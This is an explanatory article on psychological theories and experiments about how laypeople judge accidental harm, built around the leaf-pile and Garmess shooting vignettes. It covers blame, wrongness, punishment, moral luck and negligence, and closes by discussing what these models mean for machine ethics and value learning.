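# Computational models of how ordinary people judge accidental harm, and their use in machine ethics

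## What is accidental harm, and what does it mean to model people's judgment of it?

Accidental harm is harm that an agent causes without intending it, whether or not the agent was careless. A waiter who trips and spills hot soup on a guest causes accidental harm, and so does a driver who glances at a phone and hits a cyclist. Psychologists study how laypeople, those with no special training in ethics or law, judge such cases, and some researchers have turned the findings into equations and programs that predict their judgments. People who work on machine ethics are interested in these models because much of the harm a capable machine does will be accidental.

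One story that recurs in this research appears in a 2016 book chapter by Justin Martin and Fiery Cushman, and later in Nobes and Martin's *They Should Have Known Better*. Cynthia is driving home with her two brothers when they see the biggest leaf pile of the season at the side of the road near their home. The younger brother asks her to drive through it. She agrees, and feels two bumps. The story has two versions, which are identical up to this point. In one, the bumps were large sticks, which do no damage to the car. In the other, they were two children hiding in the pile, and the car kills them instantly.

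### Accident, recklessness and negligence

Cynthia drove into the leaves on purpose but did not mean to hit anyone, so her action was intentional and the deaths were accidental. *Why we forgive what can't be controlled* (Martin and Cushman, 2016), a separate paper from the same year, defines accidents by this lack of harmful intent. The definition does not settle how much Cynthia was at fault, and researchers have borrowed ideas from criminal law to address that question.

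The US *Model Penal Code* (1962), a template for state criminal statutes, has four grades of culpability. A person acts purposely when causing the result is "his conscious object", and knowingly when he is aware that the result is practically certain. He acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and negligently when he "should be aware of" such a risk but is not. Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave in the same situation. Harm that someone knowingly accepts as a side effect is a borderline case, because the person did not aim at it, yet few people would call it an accident.

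Taking a risk is reckless only if the risk is unjustifiable as well as substantial. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, which explains a state code modelled on the Penal Code, quotes the drafters' point that someone with a proper purpose, such as a surgeon, may create even a substantial risk without being reckless. Cynthia's purpose was to please her brother, which would justify very little risk to a child.

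Criminal negligence is also stricter than the everyday notion. The Penal Code and many jurisdictions require a worse lapse for a crime than for a civil claim, according to Open Casebook, an online collection of legal teaching materials. In ordinary use, negligence means failing to notice or guard against a serious risk that one should have been aware of, and recklessness means knowingly disregarding a serious and unjustified risk. Participants in experiments may not distinguish between the two. Nobes and Martin asked how negligent Cynthia was and explained "negligent" in brackets as "careless or reckless", so a high rating could mean either.

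They also rewrote the story to fit the legal grades. In the reckless version, Cynthia knows that children in the area often play in roadside leaf piles and drives through anyway. In the negligent version, she has forgotten this. In the blameless version, a car making an illegal turn swerves at her, and she steers through the leaves to prevent a crash. This last version changes both how careful she is and whether she chooses to enter the pile, so if people judge her less harshly, the lack of choice may be part of the reason.

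Negligence combines two separate things, foreseeability and due care. Foreseeability is how far someone could have anticipated the harm from what was known or knowable before the act. Due care is the set of precautions one could reasonably expect of the agent. In *Judging accidental harm*, Margoni and Surian (2021) varied the two independently, so an agent could be careful or careless whether or not they had the information needed to foresee the harm. For example, Cynthia could have got out and checked the pile on a road where no child had ever played, or driven straight in despite knowing about the children. People who rate foreseeability after reading the ending are also prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how probable an event was once it has happened.

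### Blame, wrongness and punishment

A model of how people judge Cynthia has to specify which judgment it predicts. People can rate how much she is at fault (blame), rate how wrong it was of her to act as she did (wrongness), or say what penalty she deserves (punishment).

In *Moral Judgments* (2021), a review of the field, the psychologist Bertram Malle argues that judgments of wrongness and blame serve different functions. People use the phrase "morally wrong" almost entirely for intentional acts. In a random sample of 100 uses from a corpus of American English, he found only one that arguably described unintentional behaviour. Blame extends to accidents because people also consider whether the agent was obliged to prevent the harm, and whether she could have foreseen it and was physically able to avert it. Malle treats punishment as close to a moral judgment but not quite one, and Malle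 and Robbins (2025), in *Modern Moral Psychology*, also list sanctions separately from judgments. Psychologists have measured punishment in ways that are hard to compare, from recommended jail terms to the amount of hot chili powder a participant mixes into someone's drink.

Researchers disagree about how cleanly the ratings separate. In *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) conclude from their review that wrongness depends mainly on what the agent intended and believed, while blame and punishment also depend on outcomes. In Nobes and Martin's results, blame was much closer to wrongness. Malle also describes two studies in which participants gave "wrong", "blame" and several related terms much the same ratings. Wording may explain some of the conflict. People may answer differently when asked how much blame someone *deserves* than when asked how *blameworthy* she was, and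 asking about the wrongness of an action can draw attention to its consequences. Nobes and Martin therefore asked how wrong Cynthia was, rather than how wrong her action was.

### Moral luck

Cynthia had no control over what was in the leaves. According to the control principle, as worded in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004), people are morally assessable only to the extent that what they are assessed for "depends on factors under our control". Two people who differ only in their luck therefore deserve the same assessment. Everyday judgment seems to conflict with this. Suppose two otherwise conscientious drivers forget to have their brakes checked and both sets of brakes fail, but only one driver finds a child in the road. Many of us would blame that driver more. Philosophers call it moral luck when moral assessment depends on factors outside the agent's control,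 and the puzzle is that both the principle and the harsher judgment seem right. In *Accepting Moral Luck*, Hartman accepts the harsher judgment and argues that a reckless driver who kills someone is more blameworthy than an equally reckless driver who does not.

Psychologists study the related outcome effect, in which people judge the same conduct more harshly when it happens to end worse. Finding this effect does not settle whether the harsher judgment is correct, and the effect itself should not be taken for granted. *No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) points out that philosophers and psychologists often simply assume that people judge the lucky and the unlucky differently, and tests this assumption separately for wrongness, blame, permissibility and punishment.

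### What a model of judgment is

A model of judgment takes facts about a case as inputs, combines them by a rule and returns a predicted rating. Here is an invented example. Let N stand for how careless Cynthia seems and S for how bad the outcome was, both from 0 to 10:

predicted rating = 1 + 0.6 × N + 0.1 × S

If N is 5, the prediction is 4 when she hits sticks (S = 0) and 5 when she kills the children (S = 10). Carelessness counts for a lot, the outcome for little, and their contributions add up. Another rule multiplies them:

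predicted rating = 0.1 × N × S

This rule predicts 0 for careless Cynthia with sticks and 5 with children, and 0 for a perfectly careful driver even if children die. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the level of another. The two rules happen to agree about the careless driver who kills but disagree about the careless driver who harms no one, so the second case is the one to collect ratings on.

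Most psychological theories are verbal. They specify which factors affect a judgment and in which direction, and sometimes the order in which people consider them. In Malle's account, people first consider whether the agent caused the harm, then whether she did so intentionally. They then consider her reasons if the harm was intentional, or whether she could have prevented it if it was not. Such a theory predicts that a careless driver gets more blame than a careful one, but seldom how much more.

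A statistical model has weights, like the 0.6 and 0.1 above, which researchers estimate from ratings they collect. A neural network trained on human verdicts is also a statistical model, with a very large number of weights.

A formal definition specifies, in logic or probability theory, what blameworthiness consists of. It might be how much more likely the agent's act made harm than her best alternative would have. The answer depends on whether one uses Cynthia's own probabilities or those she ought to have had. The probabilities and values used to assess the act are called the epistemic state. Researchers can calculate a number from such a definition without any data from participants, then test whether people's ratings follow it.

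Simulation programs build a model of events or minds and run it. To estimate how much difference Cynthia made, a program could replay the afternoon a thousand times with her steering around the pile and count how often the children survive. A claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently is called a counterfactual, and simulation is one way to quantify it. Close agreement between any of these models and people's ratings is weak evidence that people reach their judgments by the same steps, because quite different rules can give similar numbers.

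### Where the ratings come from

Evidence about these judgments typically comes from vignette experiments. Participants read a short story and rate it, and researchers change one feature while keeping the rest the same. Because researchers assign versions at random, a difference in average ratings suggests that the changed feature affected people's judgments. In a common design, described in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers separately vary whether the character means harm and whether harm occurs, which gives four versions. Nobes and colleagues (2023) object that researchers using this design have seldom varied, measured or controlled for negligence, and that much less is known about it as a result.

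Martin and Cushman's paper on control uses a more elaborate design. In one story, a doctor can treat a patient's hearing problem with option A, which has a 66% chance of full recovery, or option B, which has a 33% chance. If the patient does not fully recover, the doctor can publish a prestigious paper. The researchers varied whether the doctor took the better or the worse option, whether the patient recovered, and whether the doctor had a free choice or learned that an allergy ruled out the other treatment. They wrote these eight versions for each of four stories and recruited 731 participants, who each rated how much punishment the main character deserved in four vignettes. When the better option ended badly, participants assigned more punishment to people who had chosen it freely than to people who had no alternative, even though they thought better of the free choosers' character. Suspected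 malice therefore cannot explain the harsher punishment, which Martin and Cushman attribute to participants seeing the free choosers as more fully the cause of what happened.

One weakness of vignettes, which Kupfer and colleagues also raise, is that they are simple and easy to interpret, while real wrongdoing is often ambiguous, especially about what the person was thinking. The original leaf-pile story also omits Cynthia's speed and whether children play on that road, and readers may fill in these facts themselves. Researchers therefore also ask about perceived negligence, which is the participant's own rating of how negligent the agent was, as opposed to what the story was written to convey.

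### Reading the numbers

Participants usually answer on a rating scale. Nobes and Martin's blame scale runs from 0 (not at all blameworthy) to 10 (extremely blameworthy). On their punishment scale, 1 is community service, 5 is a few months in jail, 6 is a year and 10 is more than ten years. Averaging the punishment scores treats these very unequal steps as equal.

Effect size measures how large a difference is. A significance test assesses whether chance alone could easily have produced the difference, and with enough participants even a trivial difference will be statistically significant. A common measure of effect size in this literature is partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that one factor accounts for after variation due to the other factors in the design is excluded. Nobes and Martin planned their samples to detect a value of .06, which researchers conventionally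 call a medium effect.

Explained variance, or R², measures how well a whole model fits:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared distances from the average rating)

R² is 0 for a model that always predicts the average rating and 1 for a model that predicts every rating perfectly. An R² of .70 means that the model's squared errors add up to 30% of those from always predicting the average. R² overstates how well a model predicts when researchers have fitted its weights to the same ratings, so a fairer test uses new stories or new people. R² also tends to be higher when the stories range from blameless to appalling than when they are all borderline.

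Mediation analysis estimates how much of one factor's effect passes through another. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the children's deaths raise blame by 1.5 points in total. They also raise perceived negligence by 2 points, and among people who read the same ending, each extra point of perceived negligence goes with 0.5 points more blame. Then 2 × 0.5 = 1 point of the effect passes through perceived negligence, and the remaining 0.5 is direct. This split is correct only if people judge Cynthia careless first and blame her as a result. Nobes and Martin discuss the opposite possibility, defended by the psychologist Mark Alicke, that people condemn her because of the outcome and then call her careless to justify it. Both orders could produce similar figures, which is a good reason to vary how careless Cynthia is in the story as well as ask participants how careless she was.

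### Why accidents matter to machine ethics

Machine ethics studies how to build machines whose conduct meets moral standards. Value learning uses human data, such as choices, corrections or ratings, to infer what an AI system should aim at or avoid, so that engineers do not have to specify it all by hand. Accidents matter to both fields because most of the harm a capable system does will be unintended. For example, a delivery robot might park across a wheelchair ramp, or a dosing program might rely on a patient's weight from last year. A rule against intending harm would not prevent either accident. Designers need a standard for which risks a system should check for and how much precaution is enough, and people apply such a standard whenever they call someone careless.

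Agreement with people's judgments may not be the right standard for a machine. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a descriptive sense of morality, what people consider good or bad, from a normative sense, what actually is good or bad. Experiments can show how people judge Cynthia, and R² can measure how closely a model matches them, but if a machine ought not to judge her that way, a closer match does not make its judgment better. The outcome effect illustrates the problem. If people rate the same drive through a pile of leaves as harmless fun when it contains sticks and as a serious offence when it contains children, a system that learns from those ratings gets conflicting labels for a single decision, which it has to make before anyone knows what is in the pile.

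## Which facts about an accident do psychological theories say people weigh?

Three psychological theories offer different explanations for why people judge Cynthia more harshly when the leaf pile hides children than when it hides sticks. People may be reacting to the deaths themselves, taking the deaths as a sign that she was careless, or so upset that they look for reasons to fault her. In a fourth theory, the outcome matters little because people work through a series of questions about what she should and could have done.

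### Attribution theory

All four theories respond to attribution theory, the study of how people explain one another's behaviour. In its classic period, the 1960s and 1970s, researchers thought of people as "intuitive scientists" trying to work out whether someone's behaviour reflected the person or was a typical reaction to the situation (Alicke, Mandel and colleagues, 2015, *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*).

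Fritz Heider applied the idea to responsibility in 1958. In *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, Alicke (2000) lists the considerations in Heider's order: whether the person was associated with the event, caused it, could have foreseen it, and intended it, and whether there were mitigating circumstances. Cynthia caused the deaths regardless of what she knew, but she reaches the next level only if she could have foreseen them.

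In Kelly Shaver's 1985 theory, an observer judges cause first, then responsibility, then blame. Responsibility depends on the person's causal contribution, awareness of the consequences, intent, freedom from coercion and understanding that the act was wrong. Shaver mainly meant to describe how a rational observer should judge, and expected real observers to depart from this. Bernard Weiner's 1995 theory emphasises controllability. If people think the cause of a bad outcome was controllable, they hold the person responsible, become angry and may retaliate. If they think it was not, they feel sympathy and may help.

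In *Moral judgment as information processing*, Guglielmo (2015) objects that controllability is too broad, because a murderer and a careless driver could both have acted differently, yet people judge them very differently. He grants that the concept works well for unintended harms. He also co-authored the Path Model, one of the rival theories below, which uses much the same idea for accidents.

### Cushman's two processes

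Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, starts with the case of two men who drink together at a bar, drive home drunk and lose control on a slick road. One hits a tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. The other kills a girl and faces two and a half to fifteen years in prison. Their behavior seems equally wrong, but giving them the same sentence doesn't seem right.

Earlier research had split in a similar way. Attribution theorists usually asked participants about blame and punishment, and concluded that people first establish who caused the harm. Psychologists who built on Jean Piaget's studies of children's moral development usually asked how wrong or naughty someone had been, and concluded that adults judge mainly by intentions. Cushman suspected that each group's conclusion was right for the kind of judgment it had asked about.

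In one of Cushman's stories, Jenny is in a sculpture class, welding a piece of metal that her partner is holding. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or only wants to weld the metal. She either thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn the hand or thinks it will do no harm. The hand then gets burned, or the partner happens to let go in time. Varying these three facts gives eight versions of the story, and Cushman wrote eight stories this way. For each kind of judgment, 160 people read one version of every story and gave ratings from 1 to 7. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings each fact explained.

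| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

Belief mattered most for every type of judgment. Whether the burn occurred had little effect on judgments of wrongness or permissibility, but it explained about a fifth of the variation in blame and punishment. Cushman analysed the average rating for each version, which removes most of the disagreement between participants, so these factors would explain less of the variation in individual answers.

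Jenny causes a plain accident only when she neither wants nor expects the burn. In these cases, an actual burn raised judgments of blame more than judgments of wrongness, although people blamed her only slightly. Some participants might have used "blame" in a purely causal sense, as when we blame a cancelled picnic on the rain. Cushman replies that judgments of punishment showed the same pattern, and "punishment" has no purely causal sense.

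Malice affected the ratings about as much without a burn as with one. Cushman had not expected the effects of the three facts to simply add up like this. If causing harm were a precondition for blame, as attribution theorists held, malice would not matter when nobody gets hurt. He therefore proposed that people make two separate evaluations. In one, they start from a harmful event, look for whoever caused it and condemn that person. In the other, they start from the action and condemn the agent for a culpable state of mind. Judgments of wrongness depend on the second evaluation, while judgments of blame and punishment depend on both. The two evaluations conflict when harm is accidental, as when Jenny burned the hand but did not mean to. Cushman cites a 2007 brain-imaging study by Young and colleagues, which found signs of mental conflict specifically when people judged accidental harm.

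This theory predicts that people will blame a failed attacker less if the victim comes to harm in some unrelated way, because the search for a cause leads away from the attacker and distracts people from his malice. To test this, Cushman wrote a story about a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival has a deadly allergy to them. Either nothing happens, or the rival dies from hazelnuts that were already in the salad. When the rival was unharmed, 19.5% of participants gave the runner no prison time, compared with 34.5% when the hazelnuts killed the rival. In a second sample, the figures were 16% and 45%. Cushman calls this effect blame blocking. If people checked causation first and intention second, they would let the runner off in both versions, since he caused no harm in either. The result is good evidence for two evaluations, though Cushman notes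 that this experiment used a single pair of stories.

The theory is less informative about accidents. Cushman lists negligence among the relevant mental states in his introduction, but his experiments do not vary it. Participants learn that Jenny expected no injury, but not whether she should have known that metal conducts heat.

### The Path Model

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, make this objection to Cushman. His model predicts only that blame will be low when the agent had no harmful intention, whereas people in fact blame some accidents much more than others. Their own theory, the Path Model, is an ordered series of questions:

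1. Has something happened that violates a norm?
2. Did an agent cause it? If not, there is nobody to blame.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons, and do they justify it?
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it (obligation), and could the agent have done so (capacity)?

Observers' answer to question 3 determines what they consider next. They consider reasons only for intentional harm, and obligation and capacity only for unintentional harm. Obligation can come from a person's role, relationships or situation. Capacity consists of the cognitive ability to foresee the event and the physical ability to stop it. Malle and colleagues treat the cognitive ability as the basis of the legal concept of negligence.

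Cynthia, like every driver, had an obligation to avoid hitting people, and on an empty road she could have steered around the leaves. It is less clear whether she could have foreseen that children might be inside. If another car swerves at her, she is also less physically able to avoid the leaves. In an earlier chapter, *Moral, Cognitive, and Social*, Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe use the same two questions, about obligation and capacity, to explain why people blame a dog's owner when the dog bites a child in the park. Although the owner did not directly harm the child, the owner should have kept the dog on a leash and could have done so.

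The order of the questions reflects the purpose of blame, which Malle and colleagues take to be regulating other people's conduct. In their view, blame also harms the person blamed, so blamers have to be ready to justify it. It is acceptable to call something wrong without being able to explain why, but much less acceptable to say that someone deserves blame without giving a reason. Observers therefore keep track of the facts that would justify an accusation, though they can skip a question when the answer is obvious. For example, hearing that a man forgot his wife's birthday is enough to establish that he didn't mean to and that he ought to have remembered.

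Malle and his co-authors tested the order in experiments where participants read about a bad event and could ask for more information. When participants knew only that something bad had happened, they mostly asked whether someone had caused it. When they knew someone had caused it, they mostly asked whether it was intentional, and for intentional acts they asked about reasons. In another version, the researchers offered pieces of information, and the order held even when participants had only two seconds to accept or refuse each one. The pattern was less clear for accidents, where participants often asked whether the agent could have prevented the event but also asked about background details and other people's involvement.

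In a further experiment, participants read, for instance, that Eric broke Monica's arm, which most people take to be an accident. They updated their blame more slowly when they then learned his reasons, which imply that he did it on purpose and so require a change of path, than when they learned whether he could have prevented it. This supports the split between the two paths. There is little direct evidence about obligation, since most experiments use agents who plainly had one.

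### Alicke's culpable control model

In the Path Model, blame comes at the end of the judgment process. Malle and colleagues call such theories "blame-late", as opposed to "blame-early" theories, in which an initial condemnation shapes how people see the facts. Alicke's culpable control model (2000) is the main blame-early theory of accidents.

In Alicke's account, people consider how much control the agent had, which depends on whether she chose her behaviour, whether the behaviour caused the harm, and whether she wanted and foresaw the harm. Each is a matter of degree. In a typical case of negligence, someone acts on purpose and causes harm that she neither wanted nor foresaw, as Cynthia does. In a typical pure accident, the behaviour itself is unintended, as when the waiter trips. Foreseeability also matters, because people may credit an agent with some control over an outcome she did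 not foresee if they think she should have foreseen it.

People also react emotionally to the event and those involved in it. These *spontaneous evaluations* can depend on relevant facts, such as the agent's motives, or on irrelevant ones, such as race or attractiveness. A negative reaction makes people want to blame someone, which biases how they treat the evidence. Alicke calls this blame validation. They may require less evidence before blaming, exaggerate the agent's control or carelessness, or look for information that supports the verdict they favour. The reaction can also increase blame directly, without changing how they see the evidence.

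Alicke uses a 1966 experiment by Elaine Walster to show how this works for accidents. Participants read about a parked car that rolled downhill and either hit a tree stump or injured two people. They also read that the owner might not have engaged the handbrake properly. Participants blamed him more when the car injured people. Alicke suggests that the injuries upset them, so they saw the lapse with the handbrake as more negligent and blamed him more.

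One of his own experiments described a speeding driver who had an accident on a road with several hazards, including a slippery surface and an obscured stop sign. Participants were more likely to name the driver, rather than the hazards, as the main cause if he was hurrying home to hide cocaine from his parents than if he was hurrying to hide an anniversary present. Another experiment described a subway passenger who felt threatened and shot one of four teenagers who had asked him for money. Participants could choose which witnesses' testimony to read. Of those who learned that the teenagers were star athletes collecting for their football team, 75% preferred more testimony from the prosecution's side, compared with 40% of those who learned that they were gang members.

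Alicke expects these effects to be weakest when the evidence is clear, for example when an epileptic causes harm during a seizure. People can also try to correct for their reactions. Alicke, Rogers and Taylor (2018), in *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?*, still describe blame as automatic and say that people revise the evidence to fit an initial hypothesis that someone is to blame. Goulette et al. (2023), in *Blame-validation*, consider it unclear how far the resulting judgments depart from rational standards. In the cocaine experiment, for example, someone with drugs to hide may well have been driving more recklessly, in which case his motive is evidence about the cause of the crash.

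### The negligence-based account

Nobes, Panagiotaki and Martin (2023), in *Moral luck and the roles of outcome and negligence in moral judgments*, argue that researchers have credited outcomes with an influence that belongs mostly to negligence. Their account makes three proposals:

- **Negligence drives the judgment.** Especially when harm is unintentional, how culpable people find the agent depends strongly on how negligent they think she was.
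- **People assume negligence.** When a story does not mention how careful the agent was, people tend to suppose that she was careless. In Nobes and Martin's leaf-pile study, participants who learned nothing about Cynthia's caution rated her as negligent as did those who read the negligent version.
- **Worse outcomes suggest more negligence.** People infer greater carelessness from a worse result, even when the conduct they have read about is identical.

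If the proposals are right, an experiment that varies the outcome and leaves out the agent's precautions will find an outcome effect even if nobody cares about outcomes as such, because people will infer the agent's state of mind from the result. Kupfer and colleagues use the general term "backwards inference" for this.

Nobes and colleagues apply this reasoning to Jenny. The story mentions no precautions, so when her partner's hand gets burned, participants may think that she should have checked with the teacher or asked her partner to wear gloves. They would then be blaming her for what they saw as carelessness, not for the burn itself. One of Cushman's results is hard to reconcile with this explanation. In the negligence account, negligence affects judgments of wrongness as strongly as judgments of blame. If the burn made Jenny seem more careless, the wrongness ratings should have risen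 as much as the blame ratings, but they rose less.

The account overlaps heavily with the Path Model, since both treat blame for accidents as a fairly systematic response to relevant facts. It also applies this idea to judgments of wrongness and punishment, and relies more on outcomes as information about the agent. Nobes and colleagues leave open whether people who infer negligence from an outcome are showing hindsight bias or reasonably updating their beliefs.

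### One shooting, four predictions

To compare the theories, Nobes and colleagues used a story from a 1989 study by Alicke and Davis. Peter Garmess comes home early, while his wife and daughter are away, and hears loud noises upstairs. He fetches his gun, opens his daughter's bedroom door, sees a shadow move and fires, killing a man called Drake. In one version, Drake is a burglar with a criminal record. In the other, he is the daughter's boyfriend, whom Garmess has never met, and she has given him keys so that he can collect some of her things. In the 1989 study, average blame was 3.61 out of 10 for killing the burglar and 5.78 for killing the boyfriend. Punishment ratings were 2.53 and 4.53 respectively.

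Garmess deliberately fires at someone, so the shooting is not the clearest example of an accident. Nobes and colleagues therefore also asked participants to what extent he had intended to kill. To vary his negligence, they used a version in which he carries a baseball bat instead of a gun, assuming that keeping and using a gun is more negligent.

The two-process model predicts that blame and punishment will rise directly if the man whose death Garmess caused was innocent, because that is the worse result. Judgments of wrongness should stay the same, because his state of mind was the same. The Path Model predicts that the victim's identity will make no difference to blame, since Garmess had no way of knowing it, but that the weapon will matter, because he could choose what to pick up.

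According to the culpable control model, people react more strongly to the innocent boyfriend's death, so they blame Garmess more and then call him negligent. According to the negligence-based account, people first see Garmess as more negligent for killing the boyfriend, perhaps because he could have called out or phoned the police, and therefore blame him more. The table from Nobes and colleagues, shortened here, describes the predicted strength of each effect in words and includes cases where a theory makes no prediction.

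| Predicted effect | Two-process | Path Model | Culpable control | Negligence-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome on blame | Moderate | Nil | High | Nil or low, through negligence |
| Outcome on punishment | Moderate | No prediction | High | Moderate |
| Outcome on wrongness | Nil | No prediction | No prediction | Nil or low, through negligence |
| Negligence on blame | Nil or low, through intention | High | Nil | High |
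| Negligence on punishment | Nil or low, through intention | No prediction | Nil | Moderate |
| Extra punishment when negligence and a bad outcome combine | Nil | No prediction | Nil | High |
| Causal responsibility on blame | High | Moderate | Moderate | Low |

The entries for culpable control are questionable. In Alicke's account of the handbrake, the injuries increase perceived negligence, which in turn increases blame. The negligence-based account has the same sequence, and the two differ only over whether an emotional bias produces the first step. "Nil" for negligence fits a different version of culpable control, in which people blame first and call the agent careless afterwards.

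The punishment entries for the negligence-based account include two expectations that its three proposals do not imply: that outcomes affect punishment directly, and that people punish severely only when negligence and a bad outcome coincide. Nobes and colleagues added them because earlier studies, including the one about Cynthia, had found both patterns. If new data show the same patterns, they will confirm the earlier findings but give little support to the proposals.

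### Negligence and missing numbers

Cushman's model is the only one of the four without a developed account of negligence. Negligence would be awkward to add as one more mental state, because a negligent person often has no relevant belief, and people fault her for lacking one she should have had. Judging this requires a standard for what she should have known, which information about her beliefs and desires does not provide.

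Cushman is also the only one to attach percentages to his factors, but they do not work as general weights. The 22% for consequences comes from comparing harms such as a burned hand or a broken ankle with no harm, in stories that state the agent's beliefs outright. Other harms, or vaguer beliefs, might well give a different figure. He also does not specify how strongly the search for a cause suppresses attention to the agent's mind.

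In the Path Model, an observer settles each question, such as whether the agent caused the event, once an answer seems probable enough. Malle and colleagues do not say how probable the answer must seem, or how much blame a given failure of obligation or capacity adds. Alicke makes blame depend on the evidence and on the strength of the observer's urge to validate that blame, but he gives no formula either. Unless researchers measure this urge separately from blame, they can explain almost any harsh rating by supposing that the urge was strong.

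Researchers can measure the variable in the negligence-based account by asking participants how negligent Cynthia was. But calling someone careless is already a criticism, so predicting blame from perceived negligence partly means predicting one criticism from another. To predict blame for a new accident before anyone has rated it, the account would need a way to estimate negligence from facts such as speed and how often children play by the road.

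## Do people blame the bad outcome or the carelessness they infer from it?

In one story, Cynthia accidentally kills two children; in another version, she only breaks some sticks. People punish her far more severely when the children die but blame her only slightly more, and most of the extra blame is associated with a belief that she was careless. Similar patterns appear in experiments with several other stories. Researchers disagree about whether people infer the carelessness first and then blame her for it, and about whether the inference is a mistake.

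### The leaf pile

Nobes and Martin ran two studies with the Cynthia story. In Study 1, each of 343 participants read one of eight versions, which combined four accounts of her driving (no information about her care, blameless, negligent or reckless) with two endings (sticks or children). Study 2 had 341 participants from Britain and the United States. It left out the reckless account, because participants in Study 1 had judged recklessness and negligence similarly, and it added a question about wrongness. The table shows partial eta squared for each factor.

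| Rating | Outcome, Study 1 | Negligence, Study 1 | Outcome, Study 2 | Negligence, Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blame | .02 | .31 | .07 | .48 |
| Wrongness | not asked | not asked | .11 | .39 |
| Punishment | .56 | .15 | .55 | .26 |

Blame and wrongness depended mainly on how careful Cynthia was in the story, and punishment depended mainly on what was in the leaves. Outcomes also had a small effect on blame in a 2000 meta-analysis by Jennifer Robbennolt, which pooled the results of earlier studies. The average correlation was .17 between the severity of an outcome and blame, and .08 between severity and responsibility. A correlation of .17 means that severity accounts for about 3% of the variation in blame ratings.

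The jail sentences show how the two factors combine. In Study 1 the counts are for sentences of at least a few weeks.

| Version | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Careless, sticks | 4 of 84 | none |
| Blameless, children killed | 14 of 41 | 10 of 57 |
| Careless, children killed | 71 of 89 | 50 of 60 |

Most participants would have jailed Cynthia only if she was careless and the children died. Nobes and Martin call this a conjunction rule. It is closer to multiplying carelessness by harm than to adding them. The rule has exceptions, since about a third of participants in Study 1 would have jailed a driver who had swerved to avoid a crash.

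When the story left out how careful she had been, people punished her as if she had been careless. In Study 1, 36 of 42 participants gave her no punishment for hitting the sticks, while 30 of 40 gave her at least a year in jail for killing the children. In Study 2, the figures were 48 of 54 and 41 of 59.

Nobes and Martin conclude from this, unusually, that moral luck here is the good luck of the careless driver who hits only sticks, whom people call negligent and blameworthy but then let off. They see no bad luck among drivers who kill, because people punish those drivers according to their negligence. But the data show only that people punish a careless driver more when he kills than when he hits sticks. Deciding which punishment is wrong requires a prior view of what carelessness deserves when it does no harm.

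Mediation analysis suggests that the deaths raised blame mainly by leading people to perceive more negligence. In Study 1, the deaths raised blame by 0.94 points, of which 0.78 passed through perceived negligence. The direct effect was 0.13 and could easily have been due to chance. For punishment, the total effect was 5.35 points, of which 4.54 were direct.

With perceived negligence, outcome and ratings of causation and intention as inputs, the models explained 69% of the variance in blame in Study 1 and 77% in Study 2. They explained 78% and 89% of the variance in punishment, although Nobes and Martin first removed the cases that fitted worst, including 14 from the second punishment model. The good fit is partly due to the overlap between calling someone careless and blaming her. In Study 2, perceived negligence correlated .84 with blame and .86 with wrongness, while blame and wrongness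 correlated .81 with each other.

The weak effect on blame conflicts with Cushman's results, in which consequences explained about a fifth of the variation. Nobes and colleagues suggest that Cushman's participants, asked how much blame the agent deserved, answered about the outcome, while participants in later studies answered about the action. This explanation does not fit the leaf-pile studies. Participants there were asked how blameworthy Cynthia was "for the way things turned out", which directs attention to the outcome, but the effect was still small.

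### The Garmess shooting

The evidence is more mixed in studies of Peter Garmess, a fictional man who attacks a supposed burglar in his daughter's bedroom. Alicke and Davis found that people blamed Garmess more for shooting his daughter's boyfriend than for shooting a real burglar. Enzle and Hawkins (1992) then gave him a baseball bat instead of a gun in half of their stories. Their Canadian participants blamed him more for killing the boyfriend than a burglar only if he used the gun. Enzle and Hawkins concluded that people hold a bad outcome against someone only if he was already seriously negligent.

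Mazzocco, Alicke and Davis (2004) repeated the experiment in the United States and found an outcome effect with both weapons. It explained 11% of the variance in punishment and 7% in blame. They then changed the story so that Garmess was unarmed and only called out. Participants still blamed him slightly more if the man who died was innocent. In their view, people react to the outcome whether or not the agent was negligent.

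In Experiment 1 by Nobes and colleagues, with 300 mostly British participants, the victim's identity affected blame when Garmess used the bat but not when he used the gun, the reverse of the Canadian result. Nobes and colleagues suggest that British readers found keeping a gun at home so alarming that blame had little room to rise. Average blame in all three studies peaked at about 7 out of 10. The three laboratories each found a different pattern using the same story, so none of the patterns is a safe basis for a general rule.

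The weapon was also a poor way to vary negligence, because it affected perceived negligence much less (partial eta squared .04) than the victim's identity did (.19). In Experiment 2, with 241 participants, Nobes and colleagues sharpened both contrasts. Garmess carried a gun, a bat or nothing, and either the boyfriend died or a burglar ran off unharmed. Average perceived negligence was 6.96 with the gun, 5.06 with the bat and 1.31 when he carried nothing and only called out.

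The next table gives results from their regressions, which estimate how much a rating changes with one factor when the others are held constant. In Experiment 1, the outcome figure is the difference in ratings between killing the boyfriend and killing the burglar. In Experiment 2, it is the change for each extra point of perceived severity, on a scale from 0 to 10. The negligence figures are the change for each extra point of perceived negligence.

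| Rating | Exp. 1: outcome | Exp. 1: negligence | Exp. 1: R² | Exp. 2: outcome | Exp. 2: negligence | Exp. 2: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 0.29 (not significant) | 0.66 | .65 | 0.28 | 0.44 | .78 |
| Blame | −0.81 | 0.70 | .56 | 0.09 | 0.60 | .70 |
| Wrongness | 0.24 (not significant) | 0.64 | .60 | 0.11 | 0.73 | .81 |

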